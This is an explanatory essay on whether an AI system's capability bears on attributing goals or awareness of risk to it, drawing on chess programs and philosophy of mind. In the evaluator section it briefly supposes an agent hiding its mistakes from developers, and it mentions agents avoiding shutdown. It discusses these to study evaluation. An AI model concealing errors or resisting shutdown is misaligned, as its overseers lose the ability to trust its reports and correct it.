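# Does an AI system's level of capability bear on whether it has goals or is aware of risk?

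## What does it mean to say that a system is too limited to have a goal or to know a risk?

People who assess artificial intelligence (AI) systems judge how well a system does a task and whether it has mental states, such as wanting an outcome or knowing that an act is dangerous. They can easily base the second judgement on the first. Some deny that a system has a goal because it is too limited, while others say a system has one because it performs so well. A weak chess program illustrates the difficulty with both inferences.

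Chess programs mostly choose moves by search, according to the user notes for Stockfish, a free chess engine of superhuman strength. The program goes through its possible moves and the opponent's possible replies, and gives each resulting position a number that estimates who stands better. It then plays the move that leaves it with the best number after the opponent's best reply. The depth of the search is how many half-moves (moves by one side) it looks ahead. A program that searches to a depth of two and evaluates positions only by counting the pieces left on the board will miss any trap that takes longer to close, and will nearly always lose to a good club player. Is a program this weak trying to win?

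Another weak program makes the question harder. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) describes Maia, a neural network trained on games between people on the website Lichess to predict the move, good or bad, that a human of a given skill would play. Maia does no search, and it comes in nine versions for nine bands of human skill. The lower versions would also lose to the club player nearly every time. The two programs' records of defeat would look the same, but the searching program picks each move for the position it leads to, while Maia picks the move that a weak human would probably make, blunders included.

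### Skill, tendency and goal

*Capability* is how well a system can do a task at its best. *Performance* is how well it did on a given occasion, which can be much worse. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 large language models (the systems behind chatbots) each play thirty games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The 29 models without special training in reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average. They were checkmated in only 2.8%, but lost 71.9% because they failed to follow the instructions for entering a move. They also played poorly. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, blundered on 31.3% of its moves. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and those with training in reasoning already did much better, winning 45.4% of their games on average. OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, won all thirty.

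*General capability* is the ability to do many unrelated kinds of task. Stockfish plays chess better than any human but has almost no general capability, because it does nothing else. The language models in the study could write code and answer questions in dozens of fields, but most of them could not reliably beat a chess opponent that moved at random.

A *capacity* for a mental state is having what it takes to be in that kind of state at all. A person who has never heard of chess has the capacity to want to win at it, but does not now want to. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) gives one condition for the capacity to have goals, which is a persistent state that keeps track of what the system values. This condition concerns how the system is built, and a weak game-playing search program meets it because its scoring rule stays in place however badly it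 plays. So "too limited" can mean lacking skill or lacking capacity, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

A *propensity* is what a system tends to do when it is free to do otherwise. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models the difference between propensity and capability mathematically. More capability never lowers the chance of success, which is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's capability, b is the task's difficulty, a is how steeply the chance rises around that difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. Too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure, so the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, which makes success likely only when the propensity lies within a band. One of its examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance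 of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. An overcautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, though both may be able to calculate these averages.

A *goal* is an outcome that organises a system's behaviour: the system chooses actions according to whether they bring the outcome nearer, though it may never reach it. A habit of moving the queen out early is a propensity but not a goal. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an essay on AI safety, offers a working test: whether one can predict what the system will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve the goal. For the weak program, the prediction has to take into account that it looks only two half-moves ahead. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a goal organises behaviour in this way.

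A *given goal* comes from an instruction, as when someone tells a language model to win a game as Black. An *own goal* is one the system has without instruction. If the weak program has the goal of checkmate, that is an own goal, even though a programmer put it there. This distinction matters when interpreting claims that AI systems lack goals. According to *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), most current AI systems respond to prompts without keeping stable goals from one interaction to the next. That claim is about own goals, and a system could fit the description and still pursue every given goal with great persistence.

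The last term is *attribution*, the evaluator's judgement that a system has a certain mental state. People make such judgements freely. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes Heider and Simmel's classic experiment, in which participants watched triangles and circles move about and described a scene of pursuit, fear and escape. It also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the practical way to predict a chess program is often to say that it "wants" to protect its queen. This description is useful for predicting the program's moves, but it doesn't settle whether the program really wants anything.

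### Two senses of awareness of risk

Here, a system has *awareness of risk* if it represents that an act or situation may lead to harm, and if that representation can affect what it does. The definition does not require the system to feel fear, and whether any AI system is conscious is a separate question.

A system might represent that its act could harm somebody else, or that something threatens its own goal. The weak chess program has a little awareness of the second kind of risk. If a move would let the opponent take its queen immediately, the search finds the capture, the move's score drops, and the program plays something else. It cannot find a checkmate that the opponent can force in five moves, because that takes a search of nine half-moves. If the program moved the pieces with a robotic arm and a child reached across the board, nothing in the program would represent the child's hand,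 even if it searched fifty half-moves ahead.

A chatbot that warns a user against mixing two medicines may well represent a harm to that user even though no goal of its own is under threat. Worries about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves) usually concern threats to the system's own goal, for example when an agent acts to avoid being switched off. No source establishes what such behaviour involves. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) warns against treating outputs that researchers label "shutdown avoidance" as proof of an intent inside the system. Even an agent that did represent shutdown as a threat to its task might not represent the people it could hurt by resisting.

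Limits bear more directly on awareness of a risk than on having a goal. Because its search is short, the weak chess program does not represent the distant checkmate, so it cannot be aware of it. The program still has its rule for preferring winning positions to losing ones. Limits can still rule out particular goals. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) claims that more capable agents can "form or pursue" more complex goals, but forming a goal is different from pursuing it. A program that represents only chess positions cannot form the goal of earning money, while one that represents checkmate may only be bad at pursuing it.

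### The requirement view and the evidence view

The remark that a system is "too limited" can rest on either of two views about how capability relates to the mind. On the *requirement view*, some level of capability is part of what it is to have the mental state. On the *evidence view*, capability affects what the system's behaviour shows about whether it has the state, but is not part of the state itself.

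The two views give different answers about the weak chess program. If having the goal of winning requires a fair chance of winning, neither the program nor the weaker versions of Maia are trying to win. On the evidence view, the defeats don't settle whether they are trying to win, so we need other evidence, such as how each program chooses its moves. The searching program chooses moves by their effect on the position, so it is trying to win, whereas Maia chooses them for their resemblance to human play, so it is not, or at least not in the same way.

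Shimi (2020), in the essay *Focus*, argues against tying goals to success. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo would lose repeatedly to its stronger successor, AlphaZero, but it would be odd to conclude that AlphaGo had stopped aiming to win. If goals depended on results, a system would gain and lose them with every change of opponent. A defender of the view that goals require some capability could fairly reply that the requirement is skill at the game, not results against a particular rival, and that AlphaGo easily meets it. Shimi also concedes that some minimum may exist, since a player can be so bad that it becomes debatable whether the player is trying at all. This concession is compatible with both views, because such a player may not be trying, or may be trying without anyone being able to tell.

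*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses random play as a baseline that reflects the rules of chess but no strategic or tactical capability. Suppose someone gradually weakens the searching program, first cutting the search to a single half-move and then adding noise to the scores until they carry no information. The program ends up playing at random. Supporters of both views agree that it is then not trying to win, but for different reasons. Supporters of the requirement view say it lacks the skill. Supporters of the evidence view say that whether a move helps it win no longer affects which move it picks, and that the lack of skill follows from this.

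So the evidence view also requires that the outcome make some difference to what the system does. That is a much weaker requirement than being able to reach the outcome, and theories of mind differ on how much more a system needs to have a goal.

### Two doubtful inferences

"It failed, so it had no goal" leaves out how likely the system was to fail even if it had one. Suppose, using invented figures, that the weak program loses 99 games in 100 against a master if it is trying, while a program that isn't trying moves at random and loses all 100. By Bayes' rule, one loss then raises the odds that the weak program wasn't trying by a factor of 100/99, or about 1.01. It would take roughly 300 losses in a row to raise them twentyfold. If a strong program loses only 5 games in 100 against the same master when it is trying, a single loss raises the odds twentyfold. The evidence view is only that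 the same failure is stronger evidence against a goal when the system is more capable.

Even the strong program's loss might have a cause other than a missing goal. In Kolasani and colleagues' results, for example, most losses came from trouble with entering moves, which a tally of losses alone would not have shown.

"It succeeded, so it had a goal" is also faulty reasoning, because a system can succeed without selecting means to an end. A printed table of correct replies at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) never loses, but few people would say that it has a goal. The strongest version of Maia would beat most beginners at chess, though it never chooses a move because that move wins. Bengio and colleagues write that a chess-playing AI is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. That describes the searching program well, but not everything that plays good chess, and one cannot tell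 from the score which kind of program one has. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) therefore proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores one.

### What hangs on it for an evaluator

Suppose an AI agent has a goal its developers would not want, such as hiding its mistakes from them, but lacks the skill to do it. The developers notice every failed attempt, and its failures look like clumsiness. An evaluator who reasons that such a limited system cannot have this goal will approve the agent. If the goal carries over to a more capable version, the attempts will begin to work and will be harder to notice.

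This is one reason to assess tendencies as well as skills. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends assessing both, arguing that how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm depends on the system's propensity to use it. It describes the science of measuring either as still at an early stage. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have since found, across six families of language models, that the two measures together predict behaviour better than either alone.

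A wrong attribution also leads developers to fix the wrong problem. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a system that is fully able to assign staff to tasks as productively as possible but favours one gender or age group. More training in optimisation would not correct that bias. Conversely, a developer who decided that the chess-playing language models did not care about winning might try to motivate them, when the first thing to fix was how they entered their moves.

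One could refuse to attribute goals or awareness of risk to any system. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* roughly does this, confining its claims to what a system does under a stated test procedure, since several incompatible accounts of the system's inner workings can fit the same outputs. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, though it also grants that predicting complex agents depends on attributing goals to them. This restraint is a sensible guard against overclaiming, but a count of outputs under one procedure gives little guidance about a more capable successor. A correctly attributed goal gives more, because one can expect the successor to use its new skill for the same end.

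In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) try to keep that predictive use while measuring goal-directedness separately from skill. They define goal-directedness as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", so a weak system that does its best can score as high as a strong one.

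## What do theories of mind require before a system can have a goal?

A score for goal-directedness, such as the one Everitt and colleagues propose, presupposes that a system can have a goal. Philosophers disagree about what that takes. Their theories range from one so permissive that a thermostat has a goal to one so strict that a dog wants nothing. They developed these theories mostly for animals and simple machines, so applying them to AI systems often requires inference.

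### Feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines purpose by behaviour alone. Behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the system stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target is therefore purposeful, but a clock, though made for a purpose, is not, because its movement has no final condition. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's attempt during the Second World War to build a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

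Such behaviour depends on negative feedback, in which the system uses signals about how far it is from the goal to correct what it does next. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with the temperature set on its dial and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. This requires little capability, since the system only has to detect an error and act in a way that tends to reduce it.

A more capable system pursues its goal better. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, while a cat runs to where the mouse is about to be, and a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both. Rosenblueth and colleagues count all three as purposeful. A system can also have a goal and pursue it badly, as in their example of a machine that chases a moving light but overshoots, corrects too hard, overshoots further the other way and finally misses. They compare it to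 a patient with damage to the cerebellum who tries to lift a glass of water to his mouth, but whose hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

Later philosophers tried to say more exactly what goal-directed behaviour looks like from outside. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) sets out the two usual marks, both of which a falcon shows when hunting over a field. Behaviour is *plastic* if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if the system stays on course by compensating for disturbances, within some range.

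Observers recognise these marks by watching a system succeed, but some systems rarely or never do. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching at a mousehole from which no mouse comes. What makes the crouching an attempt to catch a mouse rather than a bird? The natural answer is that if a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased and caught it. Tugby gives a counterexample. Suppose that the moment a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would have put down some salmon, which the cat prefers. Then the cat would not have caught the mouse, although it was waiting for one. Adding "unless something interferes" does not help much. A list of everything that might interfere would never end, and if interference means anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the claim is trivially true.

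Tugby takes this as a reason to explore the idea that goal-directedness is a real property that explains how a system would behave, not just a summary of that behaviour. The counterexamples matter less to an evaluator, who needs evidence of a goal but not a definition without exceptions. An evaluator could still learn about the cat's goals by putting a mouse, a bird and a bowl of cream in front of it on different days, even if no single trial was decisive.

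### The intentional stance

According to Freire and colleagues' summary, Daniel Dennett held that some systems are easiest to predict and explain if one treats them as having beliefs, desires and goals. He called this strategy the *intentional stance*. Someone using it works out what the system ought to believe, given what it has encountered, and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will act rationally. For Dennett, being reliably predictable in this way is all it takes to have beliefs and desires.

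Capability matters more here than in the feedback account, because the method works only if the system acts sensibly rather than at random. But a system can be very bad at a task without being random. We can predict the weak chess program's moves by assuming that it is trying to win and allowing for its short search. Researchers have since built a formal measure of goal-directedness on this idea. A thermostat is predictable too, but anyone who knows its switching rule can already say what it will do, so describing what it wants doesn't improve the prediction.

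Critics of the stance complain that it is too easy to adopt. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot with very simple rules, credited it with understanding and empathy. Dennett can answer that the attribution should be judged by how well it predicts behavior, and that a user who believed ELIZA understood her would soon mispredict its replies. Freire and colleagues report a similar contrast from the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, who say the impression of dealing with an agent fades quickly with ELIZA but lasts through long conversations with today's language models. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate as a conversation goes on, and that even perfect consistency would not show the attribution to be right, since better performance might only strengthen the illusion.

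That last point works only against someone who thinks that having a goal takes more than being predictable in this way. For Dennett, if people could predict a system as an agent in every circumstance, there would be no further fact about its goals for them to get wrong. The disagreement about language models is therefore partly about what a goal is, and further conversation with the models will not resolve it.

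### States with a function

If a goal is more than a useful description, it could be an inner state that represents the outcome. The crouching cat would then be after a mouse because something in the cat represents mice, whether or not one ever comes. But as Tugby notes, it is hard to see how simple systems could literally contain representations. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske tried to explain how they could by appealing to the *function* of an inner state. A state has the function of producing some effect if an earlier process kept it because it produced that effect. Millikan mainly has natural selection in mind, while Dretske emphasises learning during an individual's life.

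This theory requires very little present skill, but it does require that the state, or its predecessors, succeeded often enough for the process to favour it. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, and nearly all sperm cells fail to reach an egg, although that is what their tails are for. The theory also explains why Scheffler's cat crouches at a mousehole for mice and not for cream, since crouching there got its ancestors mice.

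On this theory, the functions of an AI system's inner states depend on its training. If developers adjust a chess network after each win and loss, its inner states survive because they led to wins. The inner states of Maia, another chess network, survived because they matched the moves people made. The two networks could play equally well and still have different functions. A language model agent that receives an instruction nobody has given before is a harder case, since no earlier success involved that outcome. Millikan's theory allows for such novelty. When a chameleon sits on a background no chameleon has met before, its new colouring still has the function of concealment, because the mechanism that produced it has that function. A general mechanism for following instructions could give a new goal its function in the same way.

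The standard objection is that whether a system has a goal doesn't seem to depend on its history. Suppose lightning strikes a scrapyard and by chance assembles an exact duplicate of a target-seeking torpedo. The duplicate would chase ships just as the original does, yet on this theory it has no goal because it has no history. Tugby points out that defenders of the feedback account would disagree, because they think of goal-directedness as a "here-and-now" property that a system could have by accident. A defender of functions can consistently reply that the duplicate only behaves as if it had a goal, but it would be just as dangerous to ships. How a system is organised now matters most for predicting what it will do next. Its training history is chiefly evidence about that organisation, and its designer's intentions are weaker evidence still. Tugby cites a remark by Rosenblueth and Wiener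 that a weapon's organisation could direct it at innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions.

### Beliefs and desires in a bee

Carruthers (2004), in *On Being Simple Minded*, requires more inner structure. He argues that a creature has a mind if its beliefs and desires are distinct internal states that combine, according to their contents, to select what it does. The same belief can then serve different desires. He does not require consciousness, since he treats whether bees are conscious as a separate question from whether they have beliefs and desires.

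Much insect behaviour doesn't meet this standard, however skilful it looks. The female of an Australian species of digger wasp protects her burrow from a smaller parasitic wasp by building a tower over it, topped with a hanging bell too smooth and awkwardly angled for the parasite to enter. If an experimenter buries the tower while she is building it, she builds it higher. If the experimenter buries it after she has started the bell, she keeps working on the bell, which ends up half on the ground and useless. If there is a hole in the neck of the tower, she builds a new tower and bell on top of the hole. Each stage has its own stopping rule, and Carruthers concludes that the wasp has no conception of the goal of the whole sequence.

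Carruthers uses the honeybee as an example of a simple mind. A bee learns where nectar is in relation to the hive by tracking its own flight or from another bee's dance, in which the angle gives the direction and the number of waggles gives the distance. The bee can use the same information to satisfy different desires. If the nectar is 200 metres north of the hive, the bee flies 200 metres north from the hive when it wants nectar and 200 metres south from the nectar when it wants to go home. Bees also don't dance for nectar that is too far away, even if it is rich, so they must combine information about its quality and distance. Carruthers thinks such a mind might be capable of only a few dozen types of desire and a few thousand types of belief.

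A bee might have a separate module for each activity, such as scouting, returning to the hive or dancing, rather than a shared store of beliefs. Carruthers answers that this would require at least five modules, all repeating the same demanding calculations of direction and distance. His argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because evolution sometimes produces wasteful designs.

Calvo Garzón, in *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems*, objects that if ants and bees have minds by this standard, then so do plants, and he blames this result on Carruthers's notion of cognitive architecture. Carruthers could reply by asking whether any plant uses the same information for several ends, as the bee does. Carruthers describes caterpillars that climb towards light because the legs on their brighter side move more slowly. If a lamp is placed at the foot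 of the tree, they climb down and starve. If a plant turns to the light by a similar mechanism, it has no belief about where the light is that it could combine with a different desire.

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson requires more than Carruthers does. He holds that a creature has beliefs and desires only if it represents what its actions cause and what the results are worth, as the rats in his experiments seem to. He used an injection to make the rats sick after they had eaten a certain food. They later gave up the action that had earned them that food, even in sessions when no action earned anything, but only if they had come across the food again in the meantime and learned that they now disliked it. Carruthers thinks Dickinson mistakes one kind of means to an end for the only kind. A bird returning to seeds it has hidden needs to know where they are, but it doesn't also need to think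 that flying that way will cause it to arrive.

On Carruthers's account, a chess engine that searches is more like the bee than the wasp. It represents the board separately from the rule that scores positions, so if a programmer reversed the rule, the engine would use the same representation to try to lose. But it has only one desire, and the account leaves it unclear whether one is enough.

### Minimal rationality

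A system can have beliefs and desires without being ideally rational. An ideally rational agent would draw every conclusion that follows from its beliefs and take every action that serves its desires, but no human does this. The logician Gottlob Frege failed to see that his axioms for arithmetic were inconsistent, and nobody concludes that he had no beliefs about arithmetic. Nor could any agent meet the ideal by brute force, because checking beliefs about 300 independent yes-or-no facts for consistency would mean going through 2³⁰⁰ combinations. That is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

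In a 1981 paper on what he called *minimal rationality*, Christopher Cherniak held that an agent with beliefs and desires must make some, but not all, of the inferences appropriate to them. If no inferences were required, one could credit any belief or desire to anything, but requiring all of them would be just as bad. Cherniak's position is a form of the requirement view, since it makes some capability for inference part of having a goal. But the requirement is low, and an agent can meet it while failing to draw a conclusion that would have kept its plan from failing.

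"Some" is vague, and a critic might say that even a thermostat makes one inference, from cold to heating. Cherniak's defenders can accept the vagueness, because real borderline cases exist, such as the hopeless chess player in the previous section. They can also deny that the thermostat infers anything, since it has no second belief to combine with the first.

In practice, the difficulty of an inference matters more than the number of inferences. Suppose an agent is told to keep a server running and reads in a log that the disk will be full within the hour. If it clearly can free some space but does nothing, that is evidence that it doesn't have the goal of keeping the server running. If it misses a crash that only an expert could have predicted from two obscure settings, that is very weak evidence that it lacks the goal.

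### The generality constraint

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition on thought, the *generality constraint*, that is easy to mistake for general capability. It requires that a thinker who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* must also be able to think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*. For example, someone who can think that the cup is hot and that the spoon is wet must also be able to think that the spoon is hot. This is because the thoughts are made up of concepts, and a concept that worked in only one combination would not be a separate part of the thought.

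The constraint requires that a system can freely recombine whatever concepts it has, but it sets no minimum number of concepts. A chess engine that can represent a knight on one square and a bishop on another can also represent them with their squares swapped. If its board positions count as thoughts at all, it satisfies the constraint even though it represents only pieces and squares. A system with far wider knowledge could, in principle, fail the constraint if it couldn't freely recombine its concepts.

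The honeybee is a contested case. Bees represent where nectar and pollen are relative to the hive, but they may not be able to represent where nectar is relative to pollen. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, argues that bees do not satisfy the constraint, and that Carruthers has given no convincing reason to think they have concepts. Carruthers replies that bees may simply have no interest in such facts, just as most people have never considered whether a mountain would be harder to eat than a rock, although they could. He adds that a bee may also be unable to infer where one flowerbed is relative to another, but that this would not show that its beliefs have no parts.

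*Invertebrate Minds* goes further, arguing that humans satisfy the constraint because they can suppose things freely and reason from those suppositions, as a child does when pretending that a banana is a telephone. Free recombination would then be a product of imagination and not a condition of thinking. This is a plausible account of why human thought ranges so widely, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If a bee can represent nectar only together with the hive, there is less reason to regard the representation of nectar as a separate part of a belief, and more reason to regard the whole as a fixed routine. An experiment that gave bees a reason to fly straight from nectar to pollen would provide relevant evidence.

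### A network of beliefs and the idea of error

The strictest theory is Donald Davidson's. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he discusses a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm about a dog that chases a cat towards an oak tree. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog misses this and paws at the oak's trunk. Most people would say that the dog thinks the cat is up the oak and wants to catch it. Davidson denies that the dog thinks or wants anything, in the sense in which people do.

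One of his reasons is that a belief or desire can't exist without others. He explains an action by a belief and a desire together, a pair that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls a "primary reason", and each belief in turn depends on many others. To believe that the cat is in the oak, one has to know many things about trees, such as that they grow, have leaves and can burn. Without such knowledge, nothing would make this a belief about an oak rather than a tall thing. This view, called *holism*, is the best support for the remark that a system is "too limited to have a goal". If every desire needs a wide network of beliefs, a narrow system has no desires, however well it performs.

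But the argument does not show how large the network has to be. A bee's belief about nectar comes with beliefs about the hive, the distance and its own position, which give it some content even though the bee knows no botany. Carruthers adds that people can describe an animal's belief from outside. Someone with no idea how an ape conceives of termites can still say of the termites in a mound that the ape believes they are there and wants to eat them. A follower of Davidson can object that this identifies what the belief concerns but leaves open what the ape believes about it. Glock, in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, takes the intermediate position that animals can have simple thoughts and that holism helps to show the limits of thought without language.

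Davidson put more weight on another argument, which Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs in three premises. Anything that has desires, hopes or fears has beliefs, anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief, and anything that has the concept of belief has language. It follows from these premises that nothing without language has desires.

The second premise depends on the idea of error. Someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket, and finds none, is surprised because he realises his belief was false. Davidson argues that a creature that could never realise this has no beliefs. Murphy's teaching notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate the point with the hammer orchid, which has a lip so like a female wasp that male wasps try to mate with it. Whether the wasp is making a mistake depends on whether it was trying to mate or to have offspring, and nothing in the wasp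 determines which. As for language, Davidson thought that creatures get the idea of error from one another, through a process he called *triangulation*. When two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses, each can notice that the other is wrong.

Roskies argues that no single reading of "concept of belief" makes all the premises true. If having the concept means understanding that another person's belief can be false, children pass standard tests for it only at about four. Two-year-olds can say what they want and what they think, so the second premise is false. Other experiments seem to find the same understanding in infants who cannot yet speak, but if they do, the third premise is false. On a weaker reading, having the concept means only recognising that the world can differ from how one took it to be, as in Davidson's coin example. Infants seem to recognise this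 well before they talk. The psychologist Karen Wynn placed two toys behind a screen, one after the other, while five-month-olds watched. Lowering the screen revealed either both toys or only one, and infants in such experiments look longer at results that conflict with what they expect.

The infants' longer looking is indirect evidence, and a follower of Davidson could say they noticed something odd without realising they had been wrong. Even so, Davidson's case for requiring language is weak. Roskies points out that triangulation seems to need joint activity, not speech. Glock also finds the argument from the concept of belief uncompelling, and *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) questions why that concept should be so important.

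A weaker requirement still holds, which is that a system with beliefs should be able to register that it was wrong about something. A thermostat doesn't do this. It detects when the room's temperature differs from its setting, but the setting is a target rather than a belief about the temperature, so the difference isn't a mistaken belief.

### Language models

The debate about animals concerned creatures that act intelligently but cannot talk, whereas talking is what language models do most impressively. Freire and colleagues trace the connection between language and thought to Descartes, who held that using words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances was the only reliable outward sign of thought, and believed that no fixed mechanism could do it. He was inferring a mind from general capability, and the inference seemed safe as long as every machine failed the test. The mathematician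 Alan Turing made conversation central to his own test for machines, but he did not claim that passing it was logically sufficient for thinking.

Freire and colleagues accept describing language models as having goals, as long as the description is functional, or "as-if". They treat stronger claims about intentions or understanding as separate questions, to be answered one capacity at a time. They call an AI agent an "agentic tool", a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy but whose objectives still depend on human design and use. On the feedback account, and on Dennett's, such a system already has a goal, even if the goal comes from its users. Carruthers's account also requires the system to have distinct states for what is the case and what to bring about, and we cannot tell from a model's conversation alone whether it has them.

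Davidson's theory gives the least expected result, because he excluded the dog for lacking a wide network of beliefs and a language, whereas a large language model produces fluent text on almost any subject. An agent that fails to find a file in one folder and searches elsewhere also registers, at least in its behaviour, that its assumption was wrong. A follower of Davidson can still deny that the model wants anything. Roskies explains that Davidson took having a language to include expressing one's thoughts and understanding those of others, so the follower may argue that a model's words express no thoughts. That may be correct, but this objection differs from the one against the dog and has little to do with the model being too limited.

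The table applies each theory to a thermostat, a honeybee, a chess engine that searches, and a language model agent that carries out tasks it is given. Most entries for the machines are inferences from the conditions above. The entries for the chess engine are the same for a weak program and a superhuman one that works the same way.

| Theory | What it requires | Thermostat | Honeybee | Chess engine | Language model agent |
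|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback (Rosenblueth and colleagues) | Detecting and reducing the distance from an outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes, as it responds to each reply | Yes, when it checks results and corrects them |
| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Behaviour that attributing goals helps to predict | Barely, since the switching rule predicts as well | Yes | Yes, allowing for its search depth | Yes |
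| Function (Millikan, Dretske) | A state that an earlier process kept for its effects | Only through its designer's purposes | Yes, through natural selection | Through training, or only through its designer's purposes | Probably, but which function depends on what training rewarded |
| Belief and desire (Carruthers) | Distinct states that combine according to content | No | Yes, according to Carruthers | In part, with a single fixed desire | Open, and its text cannot settle it |
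| Minimal rationality (Cherniak) | Some of the appropriate inferences | No | Yes, a few | Yes, about chess | Yes, to judge by its behaviour |
| Generality constraint (Evans) | Free recombination of its concepts | No | Disputed | Only over pieces and squares | Yes in its text, open for the states that steer it |
| Holism and the concept of belief (Davidson) | A network of beliefs, an idea of error, and language | No | No | No | Disputed, since its words may express no thoughts |

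## Can a system be bad at reaching a goal and still have it?

Shimi argues in *Focus* that AlphaGo is still trying to win when it loses to AlphaZero. If so, a measure of goal-directedness has to count poor attempts as well as successes. Several researchers have tried to build such a measure, and much of their difficulty is deciding how poor an attempt can be and still qualify.

### Comparing a system with learners

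Shimi calls his own measure *focus*. It applies to a *policy*, the rule by which a system chooses an action in each state. To compute a system's focus on a goal, one first assigns a reward of 1 to every state that satisfies the goal and 0 to every other state. One then collects all the policies that reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to earn more reward, could produce from those rewards. These include the policies of half-trained learners, so a bad player's policy can be close to one in the collection. The closer a system's policy is to the nearest policy in the collection, the greater its focus. For policies that involve no chance, the distance can be the number of states in which the two choose different actions. A weak player whose moves match a half-trained learner's in 990 out of 1,000 positions is at a distance of at most 10, so it has a high focus on winning even if it always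 loses.

Shimi noticed that a learner could start from any policy and stop before training began. Every policy would then be in the collection, and every system would be fully focused on every goal. Some minimum of training is therefore needed, which brings back some minimum of competence. Shimi suggested that training should at least update the learner's estimate of the value of every state once. A commenter on *Focus* replied that in Go this condition is too strict if the learner must visit every position, since a player that had done so would be extremely capable. If estimates can change without a visit, as they do in a neural network, the condition is too lax. Shimi accepted that his condition failed and had no replacement.

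Wide goals cause a different problem. Every policy satisfies the goal of being in some state or other, so every system is fully focused on it. A robot that is fully focused on fetching bananas is also fully focused on "fetch bananas or beat me at chess". Shimi wanted to discount goals that are easy to satisfy, but had no formula for the discount. Another suggestion in the discussion was to compute focus in many environments and take the lowest value. One environment could be a room with no bananas and a chessboard on which the robot could give checkmate in one move. A robot that ignores the board does not have the wider goal. Shimi liked the idea but doubted that it solved the problem. It is still good advice for evaluators, because they can test competing descriptions of a goal instead of arguing about them.

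Counting every state equally can also obscure the one that matters. In one example, an agent on a row of 1,000 squares can only step forward or return to the start. One agent has learned to reach square 500 and another to reach square 501. They behave alike on every square except 500, where the first returns to the start and the second steps forward, so each has almost full focus on the other's goal. Anyone who watches the agents on square 500 can tell them apart, although Shimi was inclined to say that behaviour cannot distinguish the two goals. The measure barely reflects the difference because it gives every square the same weight.

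### How much competence a goal needs

*Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* (2021), a survey of work in AI safety and philosophy, divides competence into two parts. *Ideal accomplishment* is how far a system can get towards a goal, such as the range of opponents it can beat. *Efficiency* is how directly it moves towards the goal, such as how few moves it needs to win. The survey finds that most writers require hardly any ideal accomplishment for a system to count as goal-directed, but expect more goal-directed systems to be more efficient.

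Writers who judge goals by behaviour, as Dennett does, require a system to have some competence at reaching a goal, because a hopeless system's behaviour would not reveal what its goal was. Above that minimum, they explain the difference between good and bad chess players by what the players believe about the game, not by how much they want to win. Writers who define a goal by a system's internal structure require no minimum, since a system can have a goal that its behaviour doesn't reveal.

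Dennett's method predicts that a system will act efficiently given its beliefs, so an evaluator should judge its efficiency by what it knows. A beginner who takes sixty moves to win a game that a master would win in twenty is inefficient by any outside standard, but each move may be the best one the beginner can see. An evaluator who compares those moves with the best possible play is partly measuring skill.

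A system may have a goal even if it often passes over the action it believes would serve that goal best. The survey discusses Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, a proposed design that ranks actions by how well they serve a goal and then chooses at random among the top few per cent, to avoid the side effects of always taking the most extreme option. With 1,000 equally likely actions and a 1% cut-off, it knowingly passes over the best action nine times in ten, but its choice still depends mostly on the goal, which rules out 990 of the actions.

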